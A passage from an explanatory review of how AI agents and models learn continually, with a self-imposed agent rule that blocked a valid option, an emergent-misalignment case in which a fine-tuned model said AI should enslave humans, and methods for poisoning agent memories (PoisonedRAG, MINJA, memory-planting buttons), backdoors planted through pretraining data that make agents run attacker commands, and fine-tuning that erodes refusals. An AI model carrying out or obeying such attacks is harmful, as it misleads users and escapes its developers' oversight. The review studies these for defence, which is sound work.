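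The researchers tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, FiNER involves choosing the right label for figures in company accounts, and Formula involves financial calculations. The table gives success rates in percent. The agent wrote its notes either on separate practice tasks or during the test itself, and the reflector either had access to the correct answers or did not.

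| Test | No notes | Practice, answers seen | Practice, answers not seen | During test, answers seen | During test, answers not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | Not reported | 59.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the agent writes programs that either run or fail, so it gets useful feedback without seeing the answers. The 59.5% also depended on notes from earlier practice. Starting without them, the agent reached 56.1%. On FiNER, the agent chooses from 139 labels and gets no feedback when it picks the wrong one. The notes it wrote during that test without seeing the answers made it 3.4 points less accurate than having no notes.

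An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Patel complained of a similar loss when Claude Code summarised a long session. Zhang and colleagues avoid such losses by changing a few entries at a time.

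*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) saves lessons from failures as well as successes. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without knowing the correct result, and the system writes several lessons from the attempt. For a new task, it retrieves the most relevant lessons using embeddings. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the method raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%.

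Lessons from failures helped too. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. With Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that saves procedures rather than lessons, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when failures were included.

These tests count completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agents made fewer false statements while working. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also points out that such studies usually report success on single attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets the same score as one that always succeeds on half the tasks, although users would find the second much more dependable.

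### False lessons

On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's judge labelled only 72.7% of attempts correctly, so advice from a failed attempt could enter the memory as a proven strategy. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with different error rates and found that the success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% judge accuracy. But they introduced the errors at random. A real judge may mislabel the same kind of task every time, which would produce many copies of the same bad lesson. These copies would accumulate because ReasoningBank never deletes lessons.

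A false lesson can keep an agent from discovering the error. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own instructions against trying many other combinations, including one that would have worked. As long as the agent followed the rule, it would never try that combination.

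A correct lesson can do harm when it is applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shared memory that adds a rule for repairing one kind of software fault to the prompts for unrelated repairs. The paper proposes controlling which tasks can retrieve each lesson.

### How much agents learn from experience

If an agent improves on a familiar task, it may only be making better use of what it learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues therefore invented 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times, with three separate trials. The table compares ways of carrying experience from one round to the next. "Gain" is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

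| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier rounds | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons after each round (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Instructions it keeps revising (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
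| Procedures from successful rounds (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that complete records can work better than written lessons, because the original evidence remains available when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. The results for Kimi K3 support this, but those for Opus 5 do not. Small differences in score also mean little, because Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points, presumably by chance, even when the agent kept nothing and so couldn't learn or forget anything between rounds.

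Giving the model more freedom helped more than any particular kind of memory. In OpenCode, a program that lets a model use files and run commands, Opus 5 could look up earlier feedback or test a plan before each move. Its average rose to 53.8 and its gain to 21.3. The newer Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, the highest of any model in OpenCode. The best human player reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1) but had a lower average (53.5). The researchers picked that player for the high peak, so the human result looks better than a typical player's would.

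*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional work instead of games. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent must pass one level to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but the agents can keep notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Feedback and a second attempt at failed levels raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from having another try rather than from learning.

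### Planted documents

An attacker who gets a document into a shared collection can influence the answers of everyone whose question retrieves it. In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, an attack in which the attacker can add texts to a collection but can't change the model. Each planted text has to resemble a chosen question closely enough for the search to find it, and then lead the model to a chosen false answer. When five such texts per question were added to a collection of millions, the model gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

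The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the top few passages in the search results. If those all come from the attacker, the number of honest documents ranked below them doesn't matter. Honest documents help only if they compete with the attacker's in results for the same question, as with the poisoned ratings described earlier.

Later tests suggest that the danger depends heavily on what the system does with a document. Hossain and colleagues tested false claims about a user's preferences and found that an assistant that favoured recent text accepted 51.6% of all poisoning attempts. A filter that let only the user's own messages change the memory reduced the success rate of claims planted in outside documents to 4.8%. But a search engine can't use such a filter, because it must answer from outside documents.

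### Propaganda sites and missing sources

The best-known claim of large-scale document poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a leading question and a prompt typical of someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

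Those figures describe questions that NewsGuard chose because the network had written about them, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive propaganda. A chatbot can also get the same claim from elsewhere, because other sites and social media spread many of the same stories. The 56 links, equal to about 12% of the answers, are better evidence of influence.

In a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested the same idea on four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly when answering narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blamed a lack of other sources, which they call a data void, rather than successful manipulation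 of the chatbots.

The two explanations are compatible. A search that ranks pages by their similarity to the question will return a propaganda article if nobody else has written about the subject, and a network that publishes on enough obscure subjects can deliberately fill many such gaps. But the lack of sources explains the results better than a general takeover of chatbots does. It also suggests that chatbots could decline to answer when they find only one unreliable source, since removing one network leaves the gaps open for another. Neither test shows that the claims had entered the models' weights.

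### Poisoning a shared memory through conversation

An ordinary user can poison an agent's memory if all users share the same memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker can only send messages and read replies. Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse two patients. He asks ordinary questions about the first patient and adds a false claim that directs the agent to the second patient's records. The agent saves each question with its faulty reasoning. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the added claim, until the memory holds normal-looking questions with faulty reasoning attached. When a doctor asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these saved questions and reasoning as examples and repeats the mistake.

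Across three agents and four datasets, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attacker's messages, and later in response to 76.8% of other users' questions about the target. The rate for other users' questions ranged from 57.0% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for online shopping. Performance on unrelated questions changed little in most of the tests, so the attack would be hard to notice.

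The conditions favoured the attacker, as *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also notes. The memories held at most four records at the start, and the attacker usually sent 15 messages among 50 ordinary ones. When the number of ordinary messages rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. With 100 ordinary messages, the rate was still 88.9% on the other hospital dataset and 97.8% in the shopping test. *SMSR* (2026) derives this kind of dilution mathematically, but the shopping result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on it.

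Many current assistants save a short summary instead of a complete record. *MemPoison* (2026) found that this weakens MINJA, because the summary may leave out the reasoning the attack depends on. The paper also introduces an attack designed to survive summarising by hiding its trigger in something that looks like a name, which a summary is likely to keep word for word.

### From a web page to a saved memory

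An outsider may be able to plant instructions in an assistant's memory without an account if the assistant saves what it reads on the web. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work in which malicious pages caused browsing agents to store instructions and follow them later. The attack worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would have stopped it.

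Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different attempts by companies to plant recommendations directly in assistants' memories. The 31 companies responsible were all real businesses rather than criminals. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Most of the links were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prewritten message telling it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some also inserted entire advertisements. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

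The report is good evidence that companies attempt this, but it gives no figure for how often they succeed. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. Microsoft also did not measure how many people received biased advice.

Such an attempt may succeed without the user ever seeing a false statement. An assistant that trusts one supplier could describe that supplier's products accurately but leave out a better rival. Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts a site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

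### Telling a changed mind from an attack

When a new statement contradicts a saved memory, it may be an attack or the user may simply have changed his mind. Hossain and colleagues proved that no rule can separate the two reliably if it considers only how recent and from what source the information is. Against an attacker who imitates genuine changes as well as he can,

$$P(\text{accept a false claim})+P(\text{reject a genuine change})\ge 1-\delta$$

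where $\delta$ measures how different the attacker's claims still look from genuine changes by those two clues. It ranges from 0, when they look identical, to 1, when they never overlap. At $\delta=0.3$, a rule that rejects 10% of genuine changes must accept at least 60% of false claims.

CAPTURE therefore also considers the history of the user's preferences. When new information arrives, a small trained network chooses one of six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace the old one, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. It asks when no action is clearly the most likely, at most about once in twelve interactions. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and the system deletes it after about 14 days if nothing else supports it.

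The system also lets beliefs fade at different speeds. After $t$ days without confirmation, its confidence in a belief is multiplied by $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is 0.01 for lasting traits, 0.1 for habits tied to a project and 0.5 for passing wishes. After nine days, this factor is 0.91 for a lasting trait, 0.41 for a project habit and 0.01 for a passing wish. The researchers fixed these rates in advance, and the network supplies only a separate factor between 0 and 1 that also multiplies the confidence.

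| Memory method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 42.6% | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Favour the most recent text | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Same training labels as CAPTURE, simpler memory | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

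CAPTURE resisted attacks better than the filter on sources and still followed more genuine changes. The fourth row shows that most of this improvement came from training on labelled examples rather than from the more elaborate memory. The filter's main weakness was planted text that users had copied into the conversation. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE. The buttons in Microsoft's report exploit a similar weakness, because the planted message arrives as if the user had typed it.

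The advantage disappears when an attacker has CAPTURE's weights and can search for wording it accepts. Such attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the filter, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. When outside testers without this access wrote 240 attacks, 18.3% succeeded against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. Nearly all the test histories were synthetic. A further test used conversations from 40 volunteers, but the researchers added the attacks afterwards and assumed the users would answer every question correctly.

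CAPTURE also covers only preferences. A system can resolve those by asking the user, but it needs outside evidence to determine whether a new fact is true. That evidence is even more important when a developer wants to train the fact into the weights.

### How well the defences work

Labels that record a text's source are easy to add and stop most claims that come directly from outside documents. But if a user pastes in a sentence from a web page, or the system summarises the page and the conversation together, the label may no longer show who wrote the text.

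Giving each user a separate memory would confine MINJA to the attacker's own account. Dong and colleagues object that the attacker could hijack another user's account, but this is much harder than sending messages, and the attacker would have to repeat it for every victim. With separate memories, an agent can't use what it learned from one customer to help another, though a developer could partly restore this ability by checking lessons before copying them into a shared store. Separate memories would not stop the buttons, which write to the victim's own memory.

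A request for confirmation would probably expose many of those attempts, because users would see a recommendation they never wrote. But if users had to confirm every note, they would tire of it and soon approve notes without reading them. CAPTURE prompted users for confirmation on 7.8% of turns. About 79% of these requests were justified, and it made them in 70% of the cases where it should have. Without them, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points.

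Expiry dates remove stale memories and limit how long a false one can do harm. Dong and colleagues point out that they don't prevent an attack like MINJA, because the attacker can write to the memory just before the victim uses it. A single expiry date for everything would also be dangerous, because an assistant should remember that its user is allergic to nuts long after it has forgotten that he wanted a quick dinner on Tuesday.

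Memory audits look for entries that should not be there. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen MINJA's messages with two sets of instructions. With instructions written for the hospital agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attacks on a hospital dataset but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With general instructions to flag anything risky, it caught 53 attacks in the shopping test and 123 on the hospital dataset. It also flagged 34 of 50 harmless messages on the hospital dataset, so a hospital could hardly use this filter.

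Checking entries one at a time may not be enough to catch an attack. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses several tasks and saved experiences, each harmless on its own. An auditor would have to check combinations, and even 100 memories form 4,950 pairs. Another defence, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning in related memories to find any that differs from the rest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that this can't work for memories that are plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

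### Stored text compared with weights

Stored text is easier to correct than weights because a person can read it and delete a false line. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove outdated or private information from an agent's notes. Removing a fact from a model's weights requires further training, editing the weights or restoring an earlier version, and none of these methods produces a list of what else changed.

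Stored memories become harder to check as they accumulate. The notes in the AppWorld run had reached 18,282 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words, before they collapsed, and few users would read that much about themselves to find one bad line. A false memory can also look reasonable. In MINJA, a filter on embeddings could not separate the poisoned records from legitimate ones because the two were too similar.

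Deleting an entry may not remove its effects either. If an agent has already used a false note to write a summary or a new lesson, the false claim remains there in different words, and a search for the original sentence won't find it. To remove the claim completely, the system needs a record of which earlier entries each entry was based on. It can then delete the note and either delete the entries derived from it or rewrite them without the false claim.

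## Planted training data, weakened safeguards and leaked user data

False text is harder to remove from a model's weights than from a stored memory, so attackers who plant it in material used for repeated training can do longer-lasting damage. Repeated training can also make a model less safe or expose users' private data even without an attack.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must supply a fixed share of a model's training text, as researchers used to assume. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker who publishes web pages can't control how much other text a developer collects. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's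 training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, and a model with $N$ weights usually trained on about $20N$ tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250\times 1680}{20N}$$

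The planted documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack had required the same share for both models, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest.

As with poisoned ratings, this is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and so does little to cancel the attack. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

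In another experiment, which is especially relevant to updates, they took copies of a 6.9-billion-weight model from three points in its pretraining and trained each on text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. A copy from near the end of pretraining was as easy to poison as one from a quarter of the way through, so the additional clean training gave no protection. Clean training after the poisoning did slowly weaken the backdoor.

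Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits its conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Later fine-tuning also removed the pretraining backdoors in a test reported in the paper's appendix. A real attacker would need to get documents past the developer's filters and create a backdoor that remains after the rest of the training.

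Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more serious backdoor can persist through later clean training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then trained the models in three clean stages to operate computers as agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger was present. With the more effective type of trigger, the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 93%. With the other type, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

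Those results required about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in the attack with 250 documents. But the largest model sometimes ran the command when the researchers used only about 500,000, close to the number in those 250 documents.

### A security filter that ignored one user

Someone who supplies fine-tuning data, or a finished model, can aim at a much narrower target. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained models to sort computer-security alerts into malicious and harmless. They made 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 of them harmless. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled harmless.

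| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Target user's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result a perfect backdoor and say a security team might well adopt the poisoned model because it scores much higher than the original. However, a program that called every alert harmless would be right about 85% of the time and would also dismiss all of the target user's alerts. Both poisoned models were slightly less accurate than such a program. The paper gives no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users, so the models may have learned to dismiss every alert rather than just the target user's.

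The study still shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of rare but important errors. Even the clean Qwen model, with 86% accuracy, missed most of the malicious alerts from this user. A security team would have to measure missed attacks separately, and for different users, to notice either problem.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this even if the data contains no harmful examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on mathematics, movie-review or programming data.

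One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, for example to "I can't help", and the model usually continues as it began. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes openings like "Here are the steps" more likely for every request, including dangerous ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two further explanations from earlier research. Refusals may depend on a small number of weights, which an update can easily disturb. Models may tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

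These explanations are compatible, and all imply that the problem is hard to filter out. A toxicity detector can remove harmful examples from the training data, but it would not flag a solved algebra problem.

### Several updates in a row

A model that keeps learning goes through such training repeatedly. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. They measured how often the models complied with 240 harmful requests. Mistral 7B's average compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama 3 8B's from 5.8% to 33.5%.

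The order of the tasks mattered. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% after science questions when they came first, but ended at an average of 47.7% when they came last. A later update could also partly reverse the damage. In one order, Mistral's rate reached 72.9% after two tasks and fell to 57.9% after the third. No order brought either model back to its original rate. A developer therefore can't assume that a type of update that was safe once will be equally safe after other updates.

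To protect refusals, the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with helpful answers. Training then pushed down

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta L_{\text{replay}}+\alpha\,\text{MSE}(z,z_0)$$

The second term trains the model on the supplied safety answers. The third, a form of distillation, keeps the model's raw token scores $z$ on those examples close to the original model's scores $z_0$, where MSE is the average squared difference. The researchers used each of these two terms alone and then both together. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

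| Protection | Mistral, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| None | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Safety answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on safety answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation had few side effects because it mostly preserved the model's original behaviour, including its faults. This is acceptable for Llama, which had a low rate of harmful compliance to begin with, but not for Mistral, which had a high one. Distillation also preserves Llama's tendency to refuse harmless requests, just as it can preserve an outdated fact.

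All the methods taught the new tasks about equally well, so the task scores didn't reveal these differences. Nor did the amount of change in Mistral's internal representation of refusal. With distillation, the representation hardly changed, yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. With safety answers alone, it changed much more, and the model answered 1.0% of them.

In the two orders tested, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced Mistral's needless refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points and increased its compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points. A developer can adjust this balance but has to decide which error is worse.

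### Keeping safety separate from the new task

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tried to keep updates away from the weights that support safe behaviour. Their method estimates which directions of change in an adapter matter most for safety, collects them in a matrix $V$, and removes them from each training step $g$:

$$\tilde g=(I-VV^\top)\,g$$

Suppose an adapter had only two weights and only the first affected refusals. The rule would change a training step of $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$, so the model could still learn through the second weight. AlphaEdit protects old facts in a similar way. SafeAnchor relaxes the rule where the task and safety overlap, tests refusals after each update, and adds safety training if refusals have fallen by more than 5%.

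The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and programming in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary adapters but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. With SafeAnchor, the model averaged 61.4 on the three subjects, against 62.7 with ordinary training. The method made each training step about 18% longer and needed roughly another 12 minutes per subject to find the safety directions.

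The safety score doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which were the main drawback of the safety answers in the previous experiment. Absolute scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Guo and colleagues gave the unmodified Mistral 7B a safety score of 88.7, which means it refused at least 66% of their harmful requests, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral 7B answered more than half of theirs.

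Defences may also weaken with longer training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that several defences delayed the loss of safety but none stopped it. In the worst case, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes over the data. The loss of safety was smaller with mathematics and programming data.

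Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) are more optimistic in *Learning to Stay Safe*. Their method estimates risk throughout training and restricts updates more tightly when that risk rises. They argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from methods that don't adapt like this. Their tests showed that adaptive control can help in models with 3 to 8 billion weights, but that isn't enough to establish their general claim.

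### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on harmful examples of one kind can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws but never mentioned them (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). When they asked the model general questions, it sometimes gave illegal advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before training. The model also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods.

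Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code did not have the effect either when users in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, and that repeatedly giving users hidden security flaws makes it more like a malicious assistant in general. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, have also produced the effect.

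The 20% figure probably overstates how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers chose the questions behind it because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on a larger set written in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the effect across model sizes, even with the smallest possible adapters.

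Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety somewhat. Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well again. Most of the apparent quick return to good behaviour suggested by earlier work vanished when they controlled for answer length.

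The simplest proposed remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. Stopping at the last checkpoint with no significant difference in misbehaviour preserved 93% of what the model had learned about the task on average, and 75% in the worst case. Betley and colleagues had looked at a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and doubted that early stopping would work. A test can also miss a small difference, so a checkpoint that passes may still be affected.

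Other remedies hide some of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of three methods used in production. The methods made misbehaviour less common, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, including some with harmless prompts. A developer who repeated only the original test questions would overestimate how well the methods worked.

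Repairs to a model after harmful training are also incomplete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty as it wrote then raised the honesty score to 79.4%, above its original level, but the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time.

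### What a new version reveals about its training data

Training on private data can cause harm even when the data is accurate and doesn't make the model behave worse. Suppose a company trains its support chatbot on last month's conversations, and one of them contains a customer's address. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reproduce text from those conversations, so it may later repeat the address to a stranger. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears more often. Repeating data to help a model learn new facts can therefore also lead it to memorise private details.

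Frequent updates add another risk, because an outsider can compare the versions. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2020), Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues scored a phrase by how much an update raised the probabilities of its tokens:

$$DS(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P_{\text{new}}(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-P_{\text{old}}(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\big]$$

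Suppose an update raises the probability of each token in a four-token private phrase from 0.1 to 0.6, while each token of a common phrase stays at 0.9. The common phrase would still be more probable in the new version, but someone with both versions would give the private phrase a score of 2, the sum of its four increases, and the common phrase 0. They don't need to guess the whole phrase in advance, because they can build it one token at a time by following the largest increases.

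The researchers showed that this comparison could reveal detailed information about the text added in an update. It requires token probabilities from both versions, which anyone can get by downloading successive releases of an open model. Many commercial chatbots show only finished answers, which makes the comparison much harder. The researchers also used models far smaller than today's, so their experiments are better evidence that the method works than of the present risk.

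Later work extended the idea to membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues reported in 2022 that combining evidence from several versions of a model worked better than attacking one version alone. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that even strong membership attacks had limited success against a single large language model trained under realistic conditions. Fine-tuning on a small set of customer conversations, perhaps over several passes, gives each record much more influence than pretraining, which usually includes a document only a few times among billions of others.

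### Differential privacy and its cost

Removing names and addresses before training helps, but a filter can miss an unusual detail that identifies someone. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $S$, a training method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

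A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11% at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but can multiply it by up to about 7.4 at $\varepsilon=2$. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting how much each record contributes to a training step and adding random noise to the total.

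The same limits make learning less accurate. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 87.8% accuracy with $\varepsilon=6.7$, compared with 90.2% without privacy protection. The loss is greater when an entire model is trained this way. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights and an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, and said it was about as capable as models trained without privacy protection roughly five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation in its tests.

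Continual learning makes a differential privacy guarantee harder to maintain. If the same person's data enters ten updates, each with $\varepsilon=1$, the simplest bound on the total is $\varepsilon=10$. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so it gives much weaker protection to a fact about someone that appears in many passages.

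Differential privacy also limits what a system can learn from a single user. If only one customer reports that a shop has moved, a strongly private update should produce almost the same model as it would without that report. This would also reduce the influence of a single false claim, but it wouldn't stop the attack with 250 poisoned documents. For a group of $m$ records, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $m\varepsilon$, which would be 500 for 250 documents at $\varepsilon=2$.

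### When a model's own output returns as training data

A developer may also accidentally train a model on its own mistakes, because people publish text that language models wrote and the developer collects it for the next update. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text that the previous model wrote. Later models became worse at predicting real text and began to produce improbable sentences, a decline the researchers call model collapse.

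Rare information is likely to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces it at the same rate when it generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of the generated documents contains the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn it.

Keeping the original data greatly reduces the problem. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of it for every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data each time with adding new output to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the error from noisy data after $n$ generations is

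$$E_{\text{replace}}=nE_1,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1$$

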